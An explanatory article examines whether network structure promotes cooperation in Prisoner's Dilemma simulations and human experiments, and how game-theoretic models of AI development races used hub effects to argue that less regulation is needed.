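# Do network effects on cooperation hold when people play, and what follows for arguments about AI races?

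## What is the disagreement about?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face one, because each crew earns more by taking a larger catch, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. Biologists, economists and physicists have long asked how cooperation survives in such situations. One of the answers they have studied most is network reciprocity, the idea that cooperation may hold up better when people deal only with a fixed set of neighbours than when anyone can meet anyone.

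The support for network reciprocity comes mostly from mathematics and computer simulations. When researchers placed volunteers on networks and paid them according to their choices, most of the experiments showed no such effect. This mismatch matters outside the specialty because some modellers have used simulations of this kind to draw a conclusion about how far governments need to regulate AI development.

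### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, in an experimental currency, come from an experiment with 1,229 participants described in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012).

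| | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 7 | 0 |
| A defector earns | 10 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 3 units more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and the same amount if the other player defects. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore has a reason to defect. But if both players defect, they earn nothing, when they could have earned 7 units each by both cooperating.

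The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation (here 7), the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator (10), the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector (0) and the punishment P for mutual defection (0). In the strict form of the game, S is lower than P, so a player who meets a defector does worse by cooperating than by defecting. Here the two are equal, which makes the game a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma and a fairly easy test of cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) reports simulations in which a low S reduced cooperation more than a high T did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues noted that the available simulations predicted a high level of cooperation for the payoffs they used.

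Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator bears a cost c, and the other player receives a larger benefit b. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns b and leaves the cooperator with −c. This form is useful because a single number, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c, describes how favourable the game is to cooperation. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014), cooperators gave up 10 points per neighbour and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, for ratios of 2, 4 and 6.

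Some Prisoner's Dilemmas can't be described by b and c alone. A defector in the donation game saves c whatever the other player does, but in the table above defecting gains 3 or 0 depending on the other player's move, so no single cost fits. For such games, Rand and colleagues use a more general ratio, (R + T − S − P) / (T + P − R − S). It equals b/c in the donation game and 17/3, or about 5.67, for the table.

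On a network, a player usually has several neighbours and must choose the same action towards all of them. In the 1,229-person experiment, a player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, would earn 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

### How a simulated population evolves

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones multiply. In biology, payoffs stand for reproductive success. Modellers who apply the theory to people usually replace reproduction with imitation, so successful strategies spread because others copy them.

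Santos and colleagues' simulations are typical. The program creates 10,000 agents and randomly assigns half to always cooperate and the other half to always defect. In each generation, every agent plays one round with each of its neighbours, and the program adds up each agent's payoffs. It then compares each agent's total with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the agent may switch to the neighbour's strategy, and a larger gap makes the switch more likely. After 10,000 generations, the researchers record the average share of cooperators over the next 1,000.

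Suppose two linked agents have four neighbours each and play for the payoffs in the table. One cooperates and has two cooperating neighbours, so it earns 14. The other defects, also has two cooperating neighbours, and earns 20. Santos and colleagues' rule divides the difference of 6 by the largest possible difference between them, 40. If the program compares the cooperator with this defector, the cooperator therefore has a 15% chance of switching to defection.

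The rule doesn't include foresight, memory of who did what, or a sense of fairness. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews its main versions. In the typical set-up, all of them have agents learn from neighbours according to payoffs. This is the assumption to examine when the results don't match what people do.

In the baseline case, a well-mixed population where anyone may meet anyone, defection wins. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns on average 7x per meeting and a defector earns 10x. Defectors earn more whenever x is above zero, so cooperators keep copying them until hardly any cooperators are left.

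### What a network changes

A network consists of members and the links between them. A member's neighbours are the members it is linked to, and its degree, k, is the number of links it has. In these models, members play only with their neighbours and can copy only them.

In a homogeneous network, all members have the same or nearly the same degree. Rings and square lattices are examples. A square lattice is a grid on which each member has links to the four members next to it, with opposite edges joined so that nobody sits on a border. A well-mixed population also counts as homogeneous, because it is equivalent to a network in which everyone has a link to everyone else.

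Network reciprocity first appeared in lattice simulations that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Cooperators on a lattice can form clusters, and as Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, defectors cannot reach those in the interior. If a large block of cooperators has a straight edge with only defectors beyond it, a cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21 under the payoff table. The defector facing it has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 10, so the defector may switch to cooperating. But a single defector in the middle of the block would earn 40 while the cooperators around it earned 21 each, and defection could spread from there. Which process prevails depends on the payoffs and the copying rule. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe the theoretical effect of homogeneous networks as very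 sensitive to such details.

In a heterogeneous network, members differ widely in degree. The extreme case is a scale-free network, in which many members have few links and a few members, called hubs, have far more than average. The standard way to build one, the Barabási–Albert model, adds members one at a time and makes each newcomer more likely to link to members who already have many links. The number of members with degree k then falls off roughly as 1/k³, so members with 20 links are about one eighth as common as members with 10. Santos and colleagues used such networks because studies had found that most real biological, social and technological networks were heterogeneous.

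When degrees are uneven, unlike in a lattice, some members play more games than others. A hub with 16 links plays 16 games in a round while a member with two links plays two, so the same behaviour can earn them very different totals. If agents copy whoever has the higher total, the strategies that spread will often be those of hubs. In Santos and colleagues' simulations, this effect favoured cooperators. Cooperation rose as degrees became more uneven, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two milder dilemmas.

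### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In the literature, "networks promote cooperation" can mean either of two claims. The fixed-network claim is that cooperation is higher when members keep the same neighbours than when they meet at random. The heterogeneity claim is that a heterogeneous network raises cooperation more than a homogeneous one does.

Either claim could be true without the other. People might cooperate more with lasting neighbours even if it made no difference whether some members had three links and others thirty. The two claims are not always easy to tell apart in the simulation papers. Santos and colleagues use a well-mixed population as the reference case in their main figures and report the results for other homogeneous networks in a supplement. Comparing a well-mixed population with a scale-free network changes two things at once, because the scale-free network has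 both restricted neighbourhoods and hubs. Their comparison of mildly and strongly heterogeneous networks comes closer to isolating the effect of heterogeneity.

The best-known mathematical result in the field applies only to homogeneous fixed networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. In a very large population that follows one particular copying rule, a population of cooperators in the donation game is stable if b/c is greater than k. Wang and colleagues list further assumptions behind the derivation, including that payoffs influence copying only weakly and that no two neighbours of a member are neighbours of each other. So even in theory the fixed-network claim holds only under certain conditions, and cooperation needs a higher b/c when members have more links.

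The argument about AI depends on the heterogeneity claim. In the 2022 model behind it, simulated developers on a square lattice behaved almost exactly as they did in a well-mixed population, and marked improvements appeared only on scale-free networks. Proof that people cooperate more on a fixed ring would therefore do little to support that argument.

The two claims also call for different experiments. To test the fixed-network claim, researchers compare a fixed network with a shuffled control, in which each player has the same number of neighbours but the neighbours change every round. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed an experiment of this design with 400 players, in which 15 groups played on a fixed square lattice and 10 groups played with changing partners. Rand and colleagues used the same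 design with players on a ring, and found that the fixed network kept cooperation stable when b/c was greater than k.

Shuffling neighbours breaks up clusters of cooperators, but it also prevents players from rewarding or punishing a particular neighbour in the next round. If cooperation then falls, the loss of clusters may be the reason, or players may have stopped returning favours to people they will not meet again. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation still declined in earlier experiments where players kept the same neighbours, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

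Testing the heterogeneity claim requires more than a shuffled control. It requires two fixed networks of different shape, with the same payoffs and ideally the same average degree, so that only the spread of degrees varies. This test is much harder to run because hubs are rare, and a network needs hundreds of members to contain more than a handful of them. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues came close to the ideal by placing 625 people on a square lattice and 604 on a network with degrees from 2 to 16.

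### The dispute

In 2022, researchers who simulated AI races concluded that when developers differ strongly in their connections and influence, the conflict between speed and safety eases, and so does the need for regulation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran an experiment with people and found that cooperation fell to about 30% on both the lattice and the heterogeneous network, a level comparable to that in unstructured populations. They suggested that imposing a network structure on people "might be a sterile effort". The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about simulated developers in a race and the other is about Spanish school-leavers playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the AI model assumes that agents copy neighbours who earn more, and the players' choices in the experiment did not depend on what their neighbours earned. If companies and governments resemble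 the players more than the simulated agents, they lack the mechanism that the case for lighter regulation depends on.

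## Why do simulated agents cooperate more when some have many links?

Simulated agents copy neighbours who earn more, so cooperation spreads only where cooperators earn more than the defectors next to them. A defector always earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours, so cooperators need more cooperating neighbours than the defectors have. In simulations, this can happen when cooperators are clustered together or when they have more links.

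In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator loses 1 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains 3.

### Clusters on a lattice

On a square lattice, a cooperator surrounded by defectors scores −4, while each defector beside it scores at least 3, so the cooperator will probably soon switch to defecting. A large block of cooperators can still grow along a straight edge, as it could with the earlier payoff table, because a cooperator there scores 5 and the defector facing it scores 3.

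According to Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, each of Nowak and May's agents copied the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Under that rule, the defector at the edge always becomes a cooperator. But a lattice also limits what cooperators can earn. With four neighbours, a cooperator never earns more than 8.

### How a hub spreads cooperation

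A hub can earn far more than that. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated 10,000 agents on scale-free networks for 10,000 generations. The agents played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2. Cooperation was high across the whole range of T, and well above its level on lattices. Tomassini and colleagues repeated the simulations on networks with an average of four links per agent and got the same result.

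Suppose a cooperating hub has ten neighbours, eight of which cooperate. It receives 24 and gives up 10, so it earns 14. One of its two defecting neighbours has no other links and earns 3, which is 11 less than the hub. Santos and colleagues' copying rule divides this gap by the largest possible gap, which is 40 (ten links times the difference of 4 between the best and worst payoffs in a single game). The defector therefore has a 27.5% chance of switching to cooperation in each generation. Once it switches, the hub earns 17, which makes the remaining defector more likely to copy the hub too.

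Now suppose the hub defects. With eight cooperating neighbours it earns 24, and defection spreads from it even faster. A cooperator whose only link is to this hub earns −1 and has a 62.5% chance of switching to defection. But each switch lowers the hub's payoff by 3, and if all its neighbours switch, it earns 0.

Some neighbours will keep cooperating for longer. One with four cooperating contacts elsewhere earns 12 − 5 = 7 and compares itself with the hub only one time in five, so its chance of switching to defection starts at 8.5%. Once the hub's earnings have fallen below 7, the hub may copy this neighbour and start cooperating. Its earnings then rise as others copy it.

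So cooperation at a hub tends to reinforce itself, while defection tends to undermine itself. Masuda writes in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that a well-connected player "sticks to cooperation but not to defection". Masuda also points out that hubs in Barabási–Albert networks tend to link to one another, which lets cooperating hubs form loose clusters.

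Giving some agents many links doesn't guarantee cooperation. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) found that cooperators and defectors persist together in networks where everyone has a similar number of links, while networks where some have many more links than others push the population towards a single strategy. In those unequal networks, the outcome can depend on whether cooperation or defection gets ahead early.

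Cooperation that depends on hubs can also collapse when those hubs defect. Tomassini and colleagues let their simulated populations settle, then made one to five cooperating hubs defect. About a sixth of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs did not return to their earlier level of cooperation within 6,000 steps. Small random disturbances elsewhere in the network had no such effect.

### Total payoff and payoff per link

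The hub has an advantage because the program adds up payoffs over all links. If the program instead divides the total by the number of links, the cooperating hub earns 1.4 per link and the defector attached to it earns 3, so the hub may now copy the defector. Even if all ten of its neighbours cooperated, the hub would average only 2. A cooperator can average at most b − c, while a defector whose neighbours all cooperate averages b.

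Tomassini and colleagues ran the scale-free simulations again with payoffs per link. Cooperation fell to about the level others had found on regular and random networks. They also tried intermediate cases, dividing each agent's total payoff by k^d, where k is its number of links, so that d = 0 gives the total and d = 1 gives the payoff per link. Cooperation declined steadily as d rose, at every level of temptation. In the worked example, the hub loses its lead over the defector when d reaches about 0.67.

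Masuda kept total payoffs but subtracted an amount h for each link an agent had, whether or not it cooperated. This makes no difference on a homogeneous network, where every agent loses the same amount, but on a heterogeneous one hubs lose the most. With h = 1.5, the cooperating hub in the example would earn 14 − 15 = −1 and the defector 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the direction of copying would again reverse.

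Masuda's simulations compared scale-free networks with random networks in which every agent had eight links. Both kinds of network had 5,000 agents and an average of eight links per agent, so the comparison isolates the effect of distributing links unevenly fairly well. When two linked agents cooperated, each earned a payoff of 1 before the deduction for the link.

| Cost per link | Effect of the scale-free network on cooperation |
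|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | More cooperation, as in the earlier studies |
| 0.3 | More cooperation only for T between 1 and 1.4 |
| 0.6 | More cooperation only for T between 1 and 1.1 |
| 1 | No advantage left |

From a cost of about 0.24 upwards, agents with more links earned less, and strategies spread from poorly connected agents to hubs. At costs above 2, the scale-free network seemed to regain its lead, but Masuda attributes this to poorly connected agents keeping their initial strategies for a very long time, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations. A measurement after 5,000 generations therefore mostly reflected the initial 50% share of cooperators.

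More generally, adding the same constant to every payoff can change the outcome when agents' payoffs are totalled across their links and some agents have more links than others. An agent with ten links receives the constant ten times. If all agents have the same number of links, the constant cancels out when two agents compare earnings. Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 from every payoff could make cooperation fall. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. This is probably because hubs then out-earn their neighbours whatever they do, so whichever strategy they hold spreads.

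The hub effect therefore requires that an extra relationship is usually worth having, which is not true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. Masuda suggests that this condition fails in some environmental problems and political conflicts, where the parties cannot avoid taking part and even the best available outcome is bad.

Neither way of counting payoffs is right in every case. Tomassini and colleagues consider total payoffs more natural when some agents really do have more interactions, but find payoffs per link defensible if a well-connected agent deals less often with each contact or if maintaining relationships takes resources. For the 2022 AI race model, the choice depends on whether a developer with more connections gains more from racing simply because it has more rivals.

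### Where the rule b/c > k comes from

The field's best-known formula rests on different assumptions. Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak derived it in 2006 for a copying rule called death–birth. At each step, one randomly chosen agent discards its strategy and adopts a neighbour's. It is somewhat more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more, but its own earnings don't affect the choice. The derivation also assumes weak selection, which means that payoffs shift the chances only slightly and most copying is close to random.

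Random copying between neighbours is enough to produce clusters. According to Wang and colleagues, if each agent in a large population has k links and a share x of agents cooperate, the share of cooperators settles at x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) among a cooperator's neighbours and x(k − 2)/(k − 1) among a defector's. With four links per agent and 10% cooperators, these shares are 40% and about 7%.

The neighbours competing to pass on their strategy to the chosen agent all have that agent as a neighbour, so it gives none of them an advantage. Each also has three other neighbours. On average, a competing cooperator has 3 × 40% = 1.2 cooperators among them, and a competing defector has 3 × 6.7% = 0.2. The difference is one, and this is true for any k and any x. Cooperators therefore receive b more than defectors but lose c for each of their k neighbours, so they earn more if b is greater than ck. With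 b = 3 and c = 1, they earn more on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4.

Under the pairwise copying that Santos and colleagues used, the advantage disappears because the two agents whose payoffs the program compares are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector receives b from the cooperator. These benefits cancel, leaving the cooperator with its costs. Under weak selection on a homogeneous network, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

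A similar obstacle arises when the program first picks a successful agent from the whole population and then lets it overwrite a neighbour, because the agents a cooperator helps are again its rivals. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) proves that unequal contact strengths can overcome this. For any b/c above 1, every network with at least six members and a path that visits all of them has some set of contact strengths that favours cooperation. When b/c is close to 1, the strengths must differ extremely, so that a few members influence others but others rarely influence them. Groups of agents with the same strategy then form around these members and compete with each other, with each member earning b − c in a cooperating group and 0 in a defecting one.

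"Favours" here means only that when one cooperator is placed at random among N − 1 defectors, its strategy has a greater chance of eventually taking over than the 1/N expected by pure chance. In a population of 100, a rise from 1% to 1.1% counts. Small populations also need a higher ratio than k. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact threshold for homogeneous networks as (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For k = 4, this is about 4.3 with 100 members and 6 with 20.

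### When degrees are uneven

For networks with uneven degrees, Konno proposed in 2011 replacing k with the average degree of a member's neighbours. This is normally higher than the members' own average degree, because hubs are neighbours to so many others. A star with one hub and ten outer members has an average degree of about 1.8, but the average degree of a neighbour is about 9.2. On this approximation, cooperation needs a higher b/c when degrees are uneven, which is the opposite of what the hub simulations found.

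Allen and colleagues later found an exact solution for any network, assuming weak selection, death–birth copying and payoffs per link. They trace each agent's strategy back through the chain of agents it was copied from, until the chains of two agents meet. The longer this takes, the less likely the two are to have the same strategy. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the expected meeting times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁). Cooperators meet it when they earn more than agents two steps away, because agents who share a neighbour compete to be copied by it.

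The exact results show how rough the approximation can be. On a star, walks of one step and three steps both lead from the hub to an outer member, or from an outer member to the hub, so t₃ = t₁ and no b/c is high enough for cooperation. But if two large stars are linked at their hubs, cooperation needs a ratio of only 2.5, although most members' neighbours have enormous degrees. If many stars have all their hubs linked to each other, the threshold falls to 1.5. So in some networks, hubs can help even with payoffs per link. Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 members. In 71% of them, some ratio was high enough for cooperation, and the threshold was always greater than the average degree.

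On more typical networks, uneven numbers of links make cooperation harder in this framework. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, compared four networks of 100 members with an average of about four links each. The threshold for cooperation was higher in networks where the number of links varied more between members. They then strengthened links between poorly connected members and weakened links between hubs, which reversed the order of the four thresholds. On a network of 34 karate club members, the same change cut the threshold from 7.35 to 3.68.

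The effect of hubs also depends on how often they update their strategies and how often agents change strategy at random. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, scale-free networks needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation of four network types when all agents updated equally often, but the lowest when agents with more links updated less often. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) reports that heterogeneous networks can favour cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma when agents rarely change strategy at random, but do not favour it at any strength of selection when agents often do so.

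The hub simulations use total payoffs, strong selection and pairwise copying, while the exact theory uses payoffs per link, weak selection and death–birth copying. Because their assumptions differ, their opposite conclusions about uneven numbers of links don't refute each other. Tomassini and colleagues found that switching from total payoffs to payoffs per link is enough on its own to remove most of the hub effect.

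### How much depends on the copying rule

*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* soon questioned Santos and Pacheco's scale-free result, using simulations on the same kind of network in which the outcome depended strongly on the dynamics of the game. Tomassini and colleagues saw this dependence when they let agents copy the best earner around them. At T = 1.8, cooperation never recovered from its initial drop in about a fifth of 40 runs. This happened partly because all agents updated at the same moment, so a defecting hub could convert all its neighbours at once. When agents updated one at a time, cooperation was higher and much steadier.

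*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) provides the broadest comparison. It tests the same games under seven updating rules on several kinds of network, including scale-free networks and lattices of 1,000 agents with ten links on average. Each agent had a probability of cooperating, which others could copy. Six of the rules show the pattern.

| Rule | What an agent does | Result |
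|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Compares itself with one random neighbour and may copy if the neighbour earned more | Mostly full defection in the strict game, with a little cooperation where degrees are very uneven; much more in the weak game |
| Death–birth | Copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy, with chances in proportion to payoffs | Cooperation on all fixed networks |
| Imitate the best | Copies the highest earner | Cooperation on all fixed networks |
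| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour, whatever it earned | Average cooperation stays near its starting level on every network |
| Best response | Shifts towards the action that would have earned more | Full defection on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeats actions that paid better than it had come to expect | No network effect |

Cimini and Sánchez's strict game had R = 1, T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and P = 0, which is a donation game with b/c = 3. Agents had ten links on average, so we would expect defection under the formula b/c > k, but the death–birth rule still sustained cooperation. Their version of the rule lets agents keep their own strategy and does not assume weak selection.

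Cooperation can also fail when the formula predicts it. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, simulated pairwise copying on a square lattice under strong selection. Some of their agents could respond to signals from others, at a cost. When that cost was high enough to drive these agents out, unconditional defectors took over at a b/c of 6, well above k = 4. At a b/c of 51, cooperators survived alongside defectors. Both results are consistent with the mathematics, but they show that b/c > k is a poor guide when its assumptions don't hold.

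The lower half of Cimini and Sánchez's table matters most for predictions about people. The last three rules vary greatly in sophistication, but agents following any of them ignore their neighbours' earnings. The shape of the network made no difference to cooperation under these rules, because a hub's high earnings can't spread its strategy if agents don't compare earnings.

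## How did this become a claim about AI safety?

Two of the three researchers behind the 2006 hub simulations, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, later worked with The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira on competition in AI. The four designed a game in which developers race for a prize and can go faster by skipping safety precautions. Han, Pereira and colleagues analysed the game for a well-mixed population in *To regulate or not* (2019; journal version 2020). They used a model because data on the actual race were hard to get.

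In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues then placed the developers on networks. The claim that uneven connections lessen the need for regulation comes from this paper, which appeared in a journal in February 2022.

### The rules of the race

Two developers race to complete a fixed number of development steps, W. At each step, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Following them subtracts c from the developer's payoff and keeps its speed at 1. Ignoring them subtracts nothing and raises the speed to s, which is greater than 1. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs W/s, so with W = 100 and s = 1.5 the unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds.

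The developer who finishes first wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it. In every round, the two developers also share a smaller benefit b from product sales, in proportion to their speeds.

Unsafe development carries two risks. A developer who never takes precautions has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Someone may also discover the unsafe practice, in which case the developer earns nothing from its products in that round. Han and colleagues call this second risk a simple form of regulation. This regulation is mild because a developer caught in one round can still win B.

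The two basic strategies are to always play safe and to always play unsafe. In most of the simulations, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. In the short race, W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round and matters far more than product sales. In the long race, W is 1,000,000, so the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and sales are almost all that matters.

### Payoffs in the short race

The prize matters so much in the short race that b and c can be left out of the calculation. Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round, so the natural unit is B/W, the amount a developer would earn per round by winning the whole prize at the safe speed.

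Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns 1/2. A safe developer who races an unsafe one loses and earns 0. The unsafe winner collects the whole prize in W/s rounds, or s per round, but keeps it only if no disaster happens, so it earns (1 − p_r)s on average. Two unsafe developers finish together and each earn half of that.

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
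|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| An unsafe developer earns | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

### When safety becomes a dilemma

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)s/2, that is, when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Below that threshold, two unsafe developers earn more because the extra speed outweighs the risk.

Above the limit, both developers would do better if both were safe, but each may still have a reason to be unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer earns nothing, so playing unsafe always earns more. Against a safe rival, playing unsafe earns more if (1 − p_r)s is greater than 1/2, which means p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s). The race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in the strict sense when p_r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(2s).

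When p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), the race becomes a coordination game, in which a developer does best by matching its rival. Two safe developers have no reason to change, but a safe developer with an unsafe rival still gets nothing. If the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, playing safe earns 1/4 on average and playing unsafe earns 3(1 − p_r)s/4. Unsafe play is therefore the less risky choice until p_r reaches 1 − 1/(3s).

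Game theorists call the strategy that wins this comparison risk-dominant. Imitation tends to favour it too. In a large well-mixed population where everyone else plays the other strategy, one newcomer with the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over than in the reverse case.

The safety dilemma is the range of p_r from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), where everyone would do better if all were safe but unsafe development spreads. At any speed s, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in the lower three quarters of this range and a coordination game in the rest. With s = 1.5, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.78, and the game changes at 0.67. The next table gives an example from each part. Two safe developers earn 0.5 each in all four cases.

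| p_r | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Both do better if both are unsafe |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Coordination game, unsafe play less risky |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Coordination game, safe play less risky |

At a p_r of 0.7, safety would be hard to establish but could last once it was. In a well-mixed population, safe developers out-earn unsafe ones only if they already make up more than about 82% of developers.

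Han and colleagues checked the limits by simulating 100 developers who imitated one another. With s = 1.5, unsafe development dominated when p_r was 0.6, and safe development dominated when it was 0.9. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the same limits for a version of the game in which nobody can discover unsafe practices.

### How much the limits depend on the set-up

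More rivals make the dilemma worse. If N developers compete for one prize, the lower limit stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper limit rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers and s = 1.5, unsafe development spreads up to a p_r of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for two developers. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

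Retaliation doesn't help in the short race either. Han and colleagues added a conditionally safe strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This strategy sustains cooperation well in many repeated games, but here it left the limits unchanged. A developer who spends even one round on safety falls behind an unsafe rival, and matching the rival's speed afterwards isn't enough to catch up.

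The lower limit is more open to doubt than the upper one, because it depends on what counts as a good outcome. Han and colleagues judge outcomes by the developers' own average earnings. They also tried a variant in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too. The short-race limits stayed the same, which is not surprising because the rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. Their calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race. At s = 5, the highest speed in the network simulations, unsafe development counts as the better outcome for any p_r below 0.8. If the calculation included serious harm to the public, safety would be the better outcome at much lower values of p_r, and the dilemma would cover a wider range.

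Measuring earnings per round also matters, because two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but finish sooner, with some chance of losing it. If finishing sooner had no value in itself, two safe developers would do better at any p_r above zero.

### The long race reverses the problem

In the long race, developers' income comes from product sales, so a developer that is caught loses a lot of income. Suppose the chance of being caught is 60% in each round. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, which is half of b, minus the safety cost. Two unsafe developers each earn 1.28(1 − p_r), because when only one is caught, the other has the whole market to itself. Both therefore do better by being unsafe if p_r is below about 0.22.

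Yet each developer has a reason to play safe. With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 2.04 by playing safe and 1.28 by playing unsafe. Facing a safe rival, it earns 1 by playing safe and 0.96 by playing unsafe. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which unsafe development is the cooperative choice. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. They again consider only the developers.

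Whether regulation should promote safety, promote risk or do nothing depends on p_r, on s and on how close the prize is. The model has no regulator apart from the chance of being caught. In the two papers, a need for regulation means that imitation leads developers to an outcome in which they earn less than they could.

### Putting the race on a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the two-player game and the two unconditional strategies. Each simulated developer runs a separate race against each of its neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and the program adds up its payoffs. The researchers compared four kinds of population:

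| Population | Number of developers | Links per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | Everyone races everyone |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free, Barabási–Albert | 1,000 | 4 on average |
| Scale-free, Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin | 1,000 | 4 on average |

The two scale-free models produce a similar spread of degrees but differ in how newcomers join. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, a newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates many triangles, so a developer's neighbours are often linked to each other.

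As in the 2006 hub simulations, developers start with a random strategy and compare themselves with one random neighbour at a time. Here a developer A copies a neighbour B with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B))), where f_A and f_B are their total payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With β = 1, as in these simulations, A copies B half the time if they earn the same and more than 99% of the time if B earns 5 more. In the short race the prize is worth 100 per round, so neighbours' total payoffs usually differ by much more than 5, and a developer that compares itself with a higher earner then almost always copies it. Cimpeanu and colleagues justify the rule and the value of β partly by citing laboratory experiments with people.

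For each of the two scale-free types, they used ten networks and ran each setting 25 times on each network. The scale-free runs lasted 10,000 generations and the others 1,000. The lattice and the scale-free networks have the same average number of links, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The difference in running time weakens it slightly, because some lattice runs were slow to settle.

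### What the simulations found

The well-mixed population behaved as the formulas predicted, and the results on the lattice were nearly the same. A little safe development appeared on the lattice near the upper limit of the dilemma, where the well-mixed population had none. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference.

Earlier theory gives little reason to expect more from a lattice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of the short race, the general ratio that Rand and colleagues use in place of b/c is between 1 and 3. Because this is less than the four links per developer, the theory would not predict lasting safety there, even under the death–birth rule, which favors cooperators more than pairwise copying does.

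On the scale-free networks, unsafe development became less common across most of the short-race dilemma, and the effect was stronger in networks with many triangles. Hubs helped most when p_r was high, at values such as 0.65 and 0.78 with s = 1.5. At the low end of the dilemma they did not improve the outcome, and Cimpeanu and colleagues write that regulation would still be necessary there. *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, a short summary of the work by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, describes the region that needs regulation as "diminished, but not completely eliminated".

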